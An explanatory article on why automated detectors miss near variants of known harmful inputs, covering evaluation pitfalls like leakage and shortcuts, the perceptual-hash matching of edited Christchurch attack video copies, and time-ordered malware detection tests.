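# Why automated detectors miss near variants of the cases they were trained on

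## How a detector is trained and tested, and what counts as a near variant

An automated detector is software that labels an input as harmful or harmless. Email providers run detectors on incoming mail, video platforms on uploads, antivirus firms on program files, and AI companies on the requests people send to their models. Many detectors use machine learning. Developers collect examples that people have already labelled, and a training procedure searches for a rule that reproduces the labels. This method works well on inputs that resemble the examples, but less well, and sometimes hardly at all, on near variants. A near variant is an input that a person would recognise as the same harmful thing in another form.

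### From labelled examples to a yes or no

Suppose a book forum wants to hide posts that give away the ending of a crime novel. Moderators label several thousand old posts, marking each one "harmful" if it would reveal the culprit to someone who has not finished the book, and "harmless" otherwise.

Software then turns every post into numbers. In the simplest design these are word counts, while a neural network computes its own, less readable features. The detector multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. At first the weights are arbitrary, so the scores are useless. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct label. A spoiler with a score of 0.75 gets a penalty of −ln 0.75, or 0.29, while one with a score of 0.10 gets 2.30. The procedure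 repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the total penalty, until the penalty barely falls.

That penalty doesn't depend on why a post is a spoiler, so if the word "butler" appears mostly in spoilers, training will give it a large weight because doing so lowers the penalty.

The score is not yet a decision. In a teaching example from Google, a spam filter gives an email a score of 0.75, and someone still has to choose the threshold, the score above which the filter treats a message as spam. With a threshold of 0.7 this email goes to the spam folder; with 0.8 it reaches the inbox. Two rates describe what happens at any given threshold:

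- detection rate = harmful inputs flagged ÷ all harmful inputs
- false positive rate = harmless inputs flagged ÷ all harmless inputs

Lowering the threshold can make the detector catch more spoilers and remove more innocent posts, but it can't reduce either number.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate as the threshold moves. Google's *Classification*, a page of its machine-learning course, more usefully defines AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two spoilers score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless posts score 0.6 and 0.1, the spoiler scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. But AUC averages over every threshold,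 including those at which the detector would flag a large part of all harmless traffic, so *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) recommends looking at the curve only up to a tolerable false positive rate.

Some detectors have no visible threshold but behave as if they had one. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) repeated a published method in which a large language model answers a series of questions about a social media post and then decides whether it is hateful. They ran it on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which caught 82%, 62% and 41% of the hateful posts. Of the posts flagged by the version that caught 41%, 96% were in fact hateful, compared with 87% for the version that caught 82%. The versions differed in how readily they classified a post as hateful, so switching between them had in practice the same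 effect as moving a threshold.

### What a near variant is

A near variant is an input that differs in form from a known harmful example but is harmful for the same reason. The forum hides "The butler did it" because the post reveals the culprit; its length, its spelling and the word "butler" are incidental. A changed version is a near variant if a moderator could apply the old rule, with no new argument, and give it the same label.

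The definition therefore depends on people agreeing about the reason. Where they disagree, for example about whether a broad hint is a spoiler, they will also disagree about whether a given input is a variant or a different case, and measuring the input alone cannot settle that.

Variants can lie close to the original or a long way off. It helps to grade the distance in five degrees.

| Degree | What changes | Stand-in |
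|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Nothing | "The butler did it." |
| Edited copy | Surface details such as spelling, spacing or image quality | "THE BUTLER did it!!" |
| Same content reworded | The wording; the statement stays | "The man who served the tea turns out to be the killer." |
| Same tactic, new target | The object; the method stays | "The gardener did it," posted about another novel |
| New tactic, same aim | The method; only the aim stays | A post that names nobody but lists the pages whose clues rule out every other guest |

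An exact copy is the zero point of the scale, and a list of known items will catch it without any learning. The last post in the table, at the other end, is only loosely "near", because it shares no phrase with the first and makes no direct statement about the culprit. It still belongs on the scale because the forum would hide it for the same reason it hid the others.

Edited copies are easier to study in software code than in ordinary prose, because a programmer can change a program's text and know that its behaviour stays the same. *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023) lists the usual edits: renaming variables, inserting statements that never run, swapping a statement for an equivalent one, reordering unrelated lines and deleting comments. None of these edits alters a security flaw in the code, so in principle none should affect a detector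 of such flaws. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) applied 16 such edits to a standard test set of 2,732 functions and ran the results through two language models trained to spot defects. The predictions changed in 49% of cases. Some of them changed from "harmless" to "harmful", and some changes may have corrected an earlier mistake, so the figure is not a miss rate. But the predictions should not have changed if the models had learned to recognise the flaws themselves.

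The five degrees measure distance as a person perceives it, and a higher degree is not necessarily harder for a detector. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) presents pairs of images that look alike to people but that neural networks classify differently, along with pairs that look almost entirely different to people but that networks classify the same way. Noise too faint for a person to see can change a detector's score more than a complete rewording would.

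### Look-alikes

"The butler did the washing-up" shares most of its words with the original spoiler but reveals nothing. It is a look-alike, a harmless input that resembles a known harmful example on the surface. A near variant, by contrast, differs in form from the known example but has the same label.

A fair test needs both variants of the harmful cases and harmless inputs that closely resemble them. If the harmful training posts mention a butler, a detector that flags every post with a butler in it will do well on edited copies that keep the butler, and a detector that flags everything will catch every variant. Only the harmless inputs close to the line will show that these detectors also flag posts they shouldn't.

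Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, set out a routine for building near variants in language tasks. Experts take an item from an existing test and make the smallest edit that changes its correct answer. For example, they change a few words in a film review that grants that the premise is promising but concludes that the film "fails miserably", making it a favourable review in the same style. Because the edit is small, the original's incidental features remain, and a model that relied on them will give the old answer. The researchers built such sets for ten collections, and the models of the time scored up to 25% lower on them than on the original tests. They also used a stricter measure, which gives credit only if the model gets every item in a group of related items right. For many of the collections, one person could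 produce roughly 1,000 new items in about a week. A low score on such a set shows that the model's boundary between answers is in the wrong place, but a high score is weaker evidence that the boundary is right, since nobody can write down every input near it.

In security, the natural look-alike for a flawed function is the same function after the fix. Evertz and colleagues cite work in which language models built to detect vulnerabilities had top scores on the standard benchmarks but could not distinguish the flawed version from the fixed one. The models kept those scores even after the experimenters removed the structure of the code.

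### Why a good test score can mislead

A detector can get a top score and still have a basic blind spot, largely because of where the test examples come from. The usual practice is to shuffle one collection, train on most of it and test on the rest. This is a same-source test, and it measures how well the detector will do on more of the same. A held-out-source test uses a whole collection, time period, generator or type of attack that was absent from training. Three things tend to make the two results differ.

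Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a detector was trained on and those it receives in use. For example, a forum might train a spoiler detector on posts about crime novels and then open a section for romances, where the ending people want to protect is a wedding. The posts are different, although the labelling rule is the same. This kind of shift happens unintentionally, whereas near variants are a shift that someone may produce on purpose.

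A detector can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what makes an input harmful. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows. If nearly all the training photographs of cows show them on grass, a network can do well by detecting grass, but it will fail to recognise a cow on a beach. They also describe a system that detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. Shortcuts can arise in security data too, because harmful and harmless examples often come from different sources. Arp and colleagues took harmless Android apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese app markets, and found that a link to Google's store was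 among the five features that counted most towards "harmless". When both kinds of app came from Google's store, one detector's detection rate dropped from 96% to 85%, while its overall accuracy fell by little more than a percentage point. Researchers have since found shortcuts in detectors of attacks on AI models as well.

Test scores can also mislead because of leakage, which happens when information from the test gets into the training. Suppose someone teaches a photo app to tell two cats apart, using pictures taken in bursts, and splits the pictures at random between training and testing. For almost every test picture, the app has already trained on one taken a fraction of a second earlier. Its score will be excellent but a poor guide to how well it will work next week in different light. The same thing happens with near variants if edited copies of one item are in both the training and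 test sets. The detector can then score well by remembering particular items, and its score will look like evidence of a general ability.

Leakage is common in published research. Arp and colleagues found that 73% of 30 security papers from leading conferences used at least some data that would not be available in practice. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 later papers on large language models and judged leakage present or likely in 65%. More than half of those are "likely" cases, in which the test data were on the public internet before the model's training ended and nobody outside the company that built the model can check whether it was trained on them. To estimate the effect, Evertz and colleagues added 20% of the test data to the training data of vulnerability detectors. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct, rose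 by 0.08 to 0.11. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) still refers readers to Arp and colleagues' list of ten pitfalls as a guide to such errors.

### Many rules fit the same examples

Even with plenty of data and no leakage, the training examples may not determine which rule a detector learns. Geirhos and colleagues show this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which are slightly smaller, at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules therefore separate the two perfectly: shape, number of white pixels, and position. A same-source test cannot distinguish these rules because they all give the same answers on it. The network learned position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the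 objects.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many different rules that score equally well on data like the training data. Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. Early on, while nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infected people *I* follows

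dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) · I

where β is the rate of transmission and D the number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal only the difference β − 1/D. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 grows at 0.2 a day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and D = 2. The two curves lie on top of each other for weeks. Run the model onwards, though, and the first epidemic peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once, the second with under 5%. No amount of care in fitting the early data would have told them apart.

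The same happens in detectors of realistic size. D'Amour and colleagues trained a standard image classifier 50 times on identical data, changing only the random numbers used in training. On the usual test, all 50 models were close to 75.9% accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated images (edited copies of the test images), average accuracy dropped to about 20% and the standard deviation grew to 2.4 points. Pairs of models also disagreed on 51% of photographs that showed familiar objects in unusual settings, against 25% of standard photographs of the same kinds of object. This second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because models that are wrong most of the time have more room to disagree. A larger classifier trained on far more data was more accurate on all these tests, but separately trained versions of it also differed more on several kinds of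 degraded image than on the standard test.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a wider spread in language. They trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. They then tested the copies on sentence pairs with subject and object exchanged. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". These pairs are look-alikes, with the same words but a different answer. Accuracy on them ranged from 0% to 66%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) examined copies from this experiment and found that the better ones used sentence structure, while those that failed treated each sentence roughly as an unordered bag of words.

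D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a failure in which the shortcut really is the best available rule for the training data. Their example of such a failure is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks reflect the doctor's judgment, so a rule that ignored them would have scored worse on the test. Every copy of such a detector will tend to fail in the same way, and fixing it requires changing the data. With underspecification, a sound rule scores as well as the shortcut, and which one training produces is partly luck. A developer who trains one copy and checks only its score on test data from the same source as the training data cannot tell which problem the detector has, or whether it has one.

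### What variants do to the detection rate

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks in familiar forms and 40% of near variants. If a share *v* of all attacks are variants, the overall detection rate is

0.99 × (1 − v) + 0.40 × v = 0.99 − 0.59v

If a detector catches 99% of familiar attacks and 40% of variants, and the attacks are 80% familiar and 20% variants, its overall detection rate is 0.792 + 0.080, or 87.2%. On a test set with no variants, it would score 99%. If attackers switch entirely to variants, the rate falls to 40%, even though the detector's weights and threshold haven't changed. The overall rate depends on the mix of attacks as well as the detector, and the attackers choose the mix. Anyone who can try repeatedly and see what gets through will shift the mix towards variants.

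Lowering the threshold would flag more variants with middling scores, but it would also raise more false alarms. How much this matters depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 100 of a million messages are attacks. A false positive rate of 1% turns 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages into false alarms, so even if the detector caught all 100 attacks, only about one flag in a hundred would be right. Arp and colleagues give a milder example, in which about one input in a hundred is an attack. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate then produces 100 false alarms for every 99 hits, so about half its flags are right.

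The decision to move the threshold should depend on the extra alarms that result. Suppose the old setting has a false positive rate of 0.1%, or about 1,000 false alarms, and catches 87 of the 100 attacks at the 80/20 mix. The new setting has a false positive rate of 1% and raises the detection rate for variants from 40% to 70%, while the rate for familiar attacks stays at 99%. The detector now catches 93 attacks, six more than before, but it also raises about 9,000 more false alarms, or about 1,500 for each additional catch. At half a minute per message, a reviewer would need more than 83 hours to check all of the roughly 10,000 false alarms at the new setting.

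## Edited copies of the Christchurch attack video, 2019

In March 2019, Facebook had the video of the Christchurch terrorist attack and was searching for copies, but people still posted about 300,000 that it had to remove afterwards. Edited copies should be the easiest near variants to catch, because someone has already judged the original and the edits change only how it looks or sounds.

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killing live on Facebook. The New Zealand Classification Office's *Christchurch Mosque Attack Livestream classification decision* describes a video of 16 minutes and 55 seconds that shows the murders in first person, through a camera apparently fixed to the attacker's helmet. Facebook's account of what followed comes mainly from *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* by Rosen (2019), one of its vice-presidents.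 Fewer than 200 people saw the broadcast live, and none of them reported it. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. The video had about 4,000 views by the time the police had alerted Facebook and the company had removed it. By then, a user of the message board 8chan had also posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site.

### Why the classifiers did not flag the stream

Facebook already used classifiers to find violent video, but they did not flag the Christchurch stream. Rosen said that such classifiers need many thousands of training examples. Facebook had enough examples of nudity, terrorist propaganda and graphic violence in general, but little footage of attacks like this one because they are rare. According to the record on openparliament.ca, a Facebook executive told a Canadian parliamentary committee more specifically that AI has great difficulty recognising first-person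 video from a GoPro, a small wearable camera. If that is right, the stream was a near variant of violence the classifiers already covered, filmed from a viewpoint that was rare in their training data.

Rosen's other reason was that some live-streamed video games resemble real attacks. If the system flagged thousands of these streams, he wrote, reviewers could miss a real attack while there might still be time to alert the emergency services. Facebook carried millions of live broadcasts a day, and a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 false alarms per million broadcasts. That is a reason not to lower the detection threshold, which is a separate problem from the classifiers having too few examples to learn from. Rosen didn't give a score for the video, so outsiders can't tell whether it fell just short of the threshold or far below it.

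Facebook's stopgap was to send first-person videos of this type to human reviewers.

### What happened to the copies

Once Facebook had the video, its software only had to recognise that particular film, not massacres in general. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019), a post by the company's deputy general counsel, describes how Facebook removed the original, "hashed" it (computed a short digital fingerprint of it), and then removed visually similar uploads. Facebook removed about 1.5 million videos of the attack in the first 24 hours, blocking more than 1.2 million at upload and taking down the remaining 300,000 or so after people had posted them.

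Facebook therefore stopped about 80% of the copies it found before anyone could see them. This figure only approximates a detection rate. It leaves out copies that Facebook never found, so the share of all copies blocked may have been lower. It also averages over a day when Facebook kept adding new fingerprints, and some of the 300,000 may have gone up before it had any.

Rosen attributed the misses to the number of different versions. Facebook found and blocked more than 800 visually distinct variants. Some came from people who worked together to re-upload versions edited to evade detection. Many others came from people who weren't trying to evade detection, but who filmed a television or computer screen with a phone, recorded their own screen, or re-cut the footage for a website. Some of them wanted to condemn the attack. Many copies showed the same bookmarks toolbar as the version posted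 to 8chan, so one person's screen recording was the source of many variants.

Facebook's matching had a good record before this, but that record was in effect a same-source result, earned largely on official propaganda from groups such as Islamic State. Rosen pointed out that mainstream media don't rebroadcast that material and ordinary users don't re-share it widely, so fewer versions of it appear.

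### Two kinds of fingerprint

A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of a file. Software runs all the file's bytes through a fixed calculation that returns a string of set length, such as 256 bits (ones and zeros) for SHA-256. Identical files always give the same string, but changing a single bit of the file gives a string that looks unrelated. Saving a video at slightly lower quality rewrites most of its bytes, so its hash changes even though a viewer may notice no difference. A list of cryptographic hashes is quick to search and practically never matches the wrong file, but it catches only exact copies.

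A perceptual hash is a fingerprint of the picture. Facebook's version for still images is called PDQ, and Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019), in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, outline how it works:

1. The software shrinks the image by averaging neighbouring areas, which discards fine detail.
2. It then describes the small image as a sum of patterns of light and dark, from broad to fine. The result is a grid of 16 × 16, or 256, numbers, each giving the strength of one pattern.
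3. It finds the median of these numbers and writes a 1 for every number above it and a 0 for every other.

Recompressing a picture mostly disturbs fine detail, so only a few of the 256 numbers cross the median and only a few bits change. The software compares two fingerprints by counting the positions where they differ, which is called the Hamming distance. The strings 10110010 and 10010011 differ in the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. The software reports a match if the distance is no greater than a chosen cut-off. This cut-off works like a classifier's threshold, except that raising it makes the system flag more.

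### A toy case with 64 bits

Suppose a platform uses 64-bit fingerprints and a cut-off of 10 differing bits. The fingerprint of a recompressed copy of a known video frame differs from the original's in 6 bits, so the platform blocks the copy. The fingerprint of a heavily altered copy differs in 32 bits, so the platform doesn't block it, even though a person would immediately recognise both copies.

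Two unrelated images agree on any given bit of the fingerprint about half the time, so they differ in about 32 of the 64 bits. The altered copy's fingerprint is now about as far from the original's as an unrelated image's would be.

The platform could raise the cut-off. If the bits of unrelated fingerprints really were coin tosses, the chance that two of them differ in at most *c* positions would be

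P(*c*) = [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, *c*)] / 2⁶⁴

where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of 64.

| Cut-off | Copy that differs in 6 bits | Copy that differs in 32 bits | Unrelated pairs that match by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Matched | Missed | About 1 in 100 million |
| 20 | Matched | Missed | About 1 in 540 |
| 32 | Matched | Matched | About 55% |

A cut-off loose enough to catch the altered copy would also match more than half of everything else.

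A platform compares each upload with its whole list of fingerprints, so the chance of a false match grows with the list, even at the middle setting. With 800 fingerprints on the list, one for each variant, a cut-off of 10 would produce about 8 false matches per million harmless images. At a cut-off of 20, a harmless image would have a 77% chance of matching at least one entry. Adding a fingerprint for every new variant therefore works only if the cut-off stays strict.

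### Tests with edited copies

Real images behave roughly like the toy case, with some exceptions. McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, took a million photographs from Flickr, altered 250,000 of them in several ordinary ways and measured how much each fingerprint changed. With pHash, a widely used 64-bit method, recompression changed 0.3 bits on average, so the 6 bits in the toy case would be unusually high. However, at least one recompressed copy differed from its original in 30 bits. A small crop changed about 11 bits on average, and mirroring changed about 31, the same as the average distance between unrelated photographs.

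The coin-toss arithmetic also underestimates how often unrelated photographs have similar hashes. In some 50 million comparisons between supposedly unrelated photographs, the closest pair differed in only 6 bits, which would almost never happen with random strings. With PDQ, the closest pair differed in 10 of 256 bits. Some of these pairs may be photographs that look alike, but a platform would encounter such pairs too. Shared decoration can also make the hashes of unrelated photographs more similar. This happened under several methods, including pHash, when McKeown and Buchanan put the same black border around every photograph.

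NeuralHash, which Apple built by training a neural network, performed best overall. But mirroring an image changed 28% of its hash bits on average, and McKeown and Buchanan cite earlier work in which deliberately computed alterations defeated it. For the older methods, they suggest correcting mirrored and bordered images before computing the hash, which would deal with those edits but not others.

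Dalins and his co-authors, from the Australian Federal Police and Monash University, tested PDQ on 225,887 images of child abuse from ten police investigations. When PDQ misses a copy, someone in the police has to look at material a colleague has already assessed. PDQ's developers recommend counting two images as a match if their 256-bit fingerprints differ by no more than about 30 bits. Unrelated images differ by about 128. At that cut-off, PDQ matched 99.96% of the images whose file format had changed. It missed just over half of the images to which the researchers had added a large, opaque logo, which they call an extreme example of its kind. Cropping even a small part of an image's edge could push the difference past the cut-off. PDQ can compute extra fingerprints in anticipation of certain edits, but even the closest of these differed from the cropped image's fingerprint by about 57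 bits on average. To use them, a platform would have to double its cut-off to nearly 60 bits and accept more false matches.

Dalins and colleagues also tested TMK+PDQF, Facebook's companion tool for video, on 3,366 films. It samples 15 frames a second, describes each one much as PDQ would, and averages the descriptions over different stretches of time. Two videos match if their averages are similar enough, first overall and then in how they vary over time. The tool matched every film whose compression or format had changed. Removing a few seconds mattered little except in short films, but inserting a few seconds put most films below the required similarity. Heavy cropping and large logos also caused many misses. Re-cut and re-recorded versions of the Christchurch video had changes of this sort. Facebook also had matching tools that weren't in this test, so the results don't measure its whole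 system.

### Audio matching and shared databases

Facebook's quickest addition was an experimental system that compared soundtracks, which it deployed while copies were still spreading. The system could identify a video that had changed too much for visual matching but still had its original audio. A phone recording of a television screen might be one such copy. Replacing the soundtrack would defeat the system, and Rosen did not say how many copies it caught.

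The other fix was to treat each variant, once found, as a new known item. Facebook shared more than 800 distinct videos with other companies through a database run by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry body. Members of such a scheme exchange fingerprints, so a company can recognise a video it has never held. In August 2019 Facebook also published the code of PDQ and TMK+PDQF. Davis and Rosen (2019), in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, hoped that smaller companies would adopt the tools and that different systems for sharing fingerprints could then work together.

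The shared database has grown a great deal, to 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2024* (2025). On the toy platform, a list of that length would produce about 4,000 false matches per million harmless images even at the strict cut-off of 10, which is one reason to use 256-bit hashes rather than 64-bit ones. A wrong entry is a separate risk, because every member that relies on the list could repeat the mistake. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, a working group and outside researchers drew up recommendations on accuracy and transparency, which GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025.

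### Matching in 2025 and 2026

GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that the forum activated its emergency procedure for attacks with an online element seven times in 2024 and 14 times in 2025, though the counts may not be strictly comparable because it revised the procedure in 2025. GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026) describes an activation over content from the perpetrator of an attack in Banga, in the Philippines. GIFCT ended that activation on 21 September 2026, another for Rome the next day, and a third for Kuching, in Malaysia, on 22 October. These activations show that companies now have a routine for alerting one another, but not what share of the copies they caught. The measured results on edited copies still come mainly from the tests of 2019 and 2022, so it is unclear whether companies would catch more of the copies of a video with 800 variants today.

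Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, used its legal powers to question several platforms about the period from April 2023 to February 2024. Its *Summary of industry responses to mandatory transparency notices* (2025) reports that Google used hash-matching only for exact copies of terrorist material, which the regulator called concerning given the 800 variants of the Christchurch video. After Google supplied more information, eSafety's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) reported that YouTube had used machine-learning classifiers to find altered versions alongside its cryptographic hashes, and that Google Drive had used a partial-matching tool on shared videos. The criticism of exact matching therefore applies only to YouTube's hashes, and the addendum gives no detection rate for the classifiers.

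eSafety says some hash-matching systems have a reported error rate as low as 1 in 50 billion. That figure presumably counts false matches. A cryptographic hash would have a false-match rate at least as low, but it would miss every edited copy.

A shared fingerprint also helps only where a company checks uploads against it. Google used fingerprints from GIFCT for YouTube and Drive but did not compare them with images uploaded to its AI model Gemini. Telegram matched uploads against material it had removed itself and did not use GIFCT's fingerprints, though it later told eSafety that it routinely reviewed databases compiled by the European police agency Europol. WhatsApp launched its public Channels in June 2023 without matching for known terrorist material but had added matching by May 2024.

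A copy that stays online does not prove that matching failed. The SPLC, an American civil-rights group, tracked the Christchurch video and those of later attacks in Halle and Buffalo across more than 20 platforms. It used commercial software that helps creators find their own audio and video, so software could still recognise at least the copies it found. When the group reported videos to X, the company first replied that the videos did not break its rules, then removed them after a request for comment.

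Fingerprint matching cannot detect a first broadcast or newly generated fake footage, because there is no fingerprint on file to compare either with. During the period eSafety examined, WhatsApp had no means of detecting livestreamed terrorist material. Neither did Telegram in its channel broadcasts and group video calls, or Meta, Facebook's parent company, in its group video service, Messenger Rooms.

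## Malware detectors tested on malware that appeared later

Antivirus firms also keep lists of known files, but a list of file hashes misses a slightly changed program just as it misses a recompressed video. New files also arrive too fast for people to examine each one. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft report that the company blocked 4.5 million new malware files every day in 2025. Firms therefore train detectors to judge files that nobody has examined. Researchers usually know when a file first appeared, so they can train a detector on one period and test it on the next. This shows how well it detects variants that real attackers produced.

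### What the detector looks at

Most malware detectors use static features, which software can read from a file without running it. For a Windows program, these include the file's size, the system functions it calls, the text inside it and how often each byte value occurs. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that turns these features into 2,568 numbers. Drebin, an Android detector from 2014, checks an app for each item on a very long list, which includes permissions and web addresses. It then adds up the weights of the items it finds to get the app's score.

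Suppose the malware is a prank app that turns the phone's screen upside down. The detector has learned a weight of 1.2 for permission to control the display, 0.9 for the text "flip!" and 0.8 for a certain web address. Its threshold is 2. The first version of the app has all three features and scores 2.9, so the detector flags it. The next version uses a different text and address, so it scores 1.2 and the detector misses it, although it still turns the screen upside down.

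A malware family is a group of malicious programs that share an origin and much of their code, and later members are often near variants of earlier ones. *Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (2026) lists the usual changes as obfuscation (making code hard to read), packing (compressing or encrypting a program until it runs), and changes to code structure. *LAMDA* (2025) gives the example of SoumniBot, an Android trojan that obfuscates its manifest, the file in which an app declares its permissions and components. Drebin takes many of its features from that file. Saul and colleagues point out that attackers can change static features without changing what the program does, but changing its behaviour while still doing the intended harm is much harder.

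Researchers call the resulting problem concept drift. According to *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026), the term strictly means a change over time in the relation between the inputs and the label. In malware research it usually covers any distribution shift over time, including new malware families and changes in harmless software. Malware developers cause some of this shift deliberately. Saul and colleagues cite evidence that developers check early versions against public scanning services and revise them until no product raises an alarm.

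### How shuffled tests inflated the scores

For years, researchers mostly tested malware detectors on same-source data, shuffling together files from several years. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed in *TESSERACT* how badly this could overstate a detector's ability. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and used them to re-test two prominent detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid. MaMaDroid classifies apps by how their functions call one another.

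Shuffling is a form of leakage. The detector can train on malware from 2016 and then face a test on malware from 2014. Almost every family in the test also has a relative in the training data, which makes the other members easier to recognise, whereas in use some families are entirely new. In a test of how well the detectors recognised malware older than their training data, Drebin had an F1 score of 0.76, against 0.58 on malware that came later. (Both misses and wrong flags lower F1.)

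The share of malware in the test also affects a detector's score. A detector that catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps would have an F1 of 0.71 on a test with 100 malicious and 900 harmless apps, where it would make 80 correct flags and 45 wrong ones. The same detector would have an F1 of 0.89 on a test with 900 malicious and 100 harmless apps, where it would make 720 correct flags and 5 wrong ones. Pendlebury and colleagues found estimates of between 6% and 18.8% for the share of malware among Android apps and settled on 10%. MaMaDroid's published score of up to 0.99 came from a test in which 86% of the apps were malicious.

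The table gives the F1 scores from their re-runs. In each row, the share of malware is the same in the training and test data. "Time order" means training on data from 2014 and testing on data from 2015 and 2016.

| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shuffled, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Time order, 90% malware | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Time order, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

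The score in the third row is less reassuring than it looks, because a useless detector can also score well when most of the test apps are malicious. If 90% of the apps are malicious, a program that flags every app catches all the malware and is right about 90% of its flags, which gives an F1 of 0.95. With 10% malware, the same program scores 0.18. A test set that is mostly malware can therefore hide all of the decline in a detector's performance over time.

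Pendlebury and colleagues turned these findings into three rules. All training examples must be older than all test examples, the share of malware in the test must be realistic, and the malicious and harmless apps in each period must come from the same dates. Without the last rule, the harmless apps could be newer, and a detector could separate the two groups by looking for Android functions that didn't exist when the malware appeared. Mismatched dates can make a score too high or too low. They raised MaMaDroid's score from 0.32 to 0.65. In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, and the same mistake lowered Drebin's score from 0.47 to 0.30.

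### The area under time

A single score for two years of testing says little about when a detector began to fail. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore computed a score for every month and summarised the curve as the area under time, or AUT:

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] / 2, summed over k = 1 to N − 1

Here *N* is the number of periods and f(k) is the score in period *k*. Each term is the average of the scores in two neighbouring periods. For scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50, the three averages are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55. They add up to 2.10, and dividing by 3 gives an AUT of 0.70.

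Over the 24 test months, the AUT of the F1 score was 0.58 for Drebin and 0.32 for MaMaDroid. Drebin's detection rate had an AUT of 0.48, so it missed about half the malware in an average month, but around three-quarters of the apps it flagged were malicious.

A detector that scored 0.70 in every period would have the same AUT as the declining detector in the example, so AUT alone doesn't show whether a detector is getting worse. Kan and colleagues therefore also computed AUT for each year. Drebin's AUT was 0.50 over four years, but its yearly values were 0.72, 0.51, 0.39 and 0.39. The longer test also overturned an earlier result. In the original study, a neural network using Drebin's features had the highest AUT, at 0.64. Over four years its AUT was 0.49, almost the same as Drebin's.

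Drift was milder outside Android. Kan and colleagues trained a detector on three months of Windows files from 2017, and its AUT over the next 21 months was 0.80. A detector of malicious PDFs scored 0.97, but that test covered only ten weeks. Kan and colleagues suggest that Windows and the PDF format change more slowly than Android.

### Time-ordered tests in 2025 and 2026

EMBER2024 is the largest recent test of this kind for Windows, though it also includes Android, Linux and PDF files. Joyce and colleagues gathered more than 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. VirusTotal is a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. They trained a standard detector, built from many small decision trees, on files from the first 52 weeks and tested it on files from the next 12. It caught 94.48% of the malware at a false positive rate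 of 1%.

That is a good result, but the test's design made it easier to achieve. Joyce and colleagues discarded files without a clear verdict from the antivirus products, which are often the hard ones. They also removed near-duplicates only within the same week, so the test could still contain close relatives of training files. Real uploads include such relatives too, so the 94% is a realistic average, but it is a weak guide to how the detector handles less familiar files.

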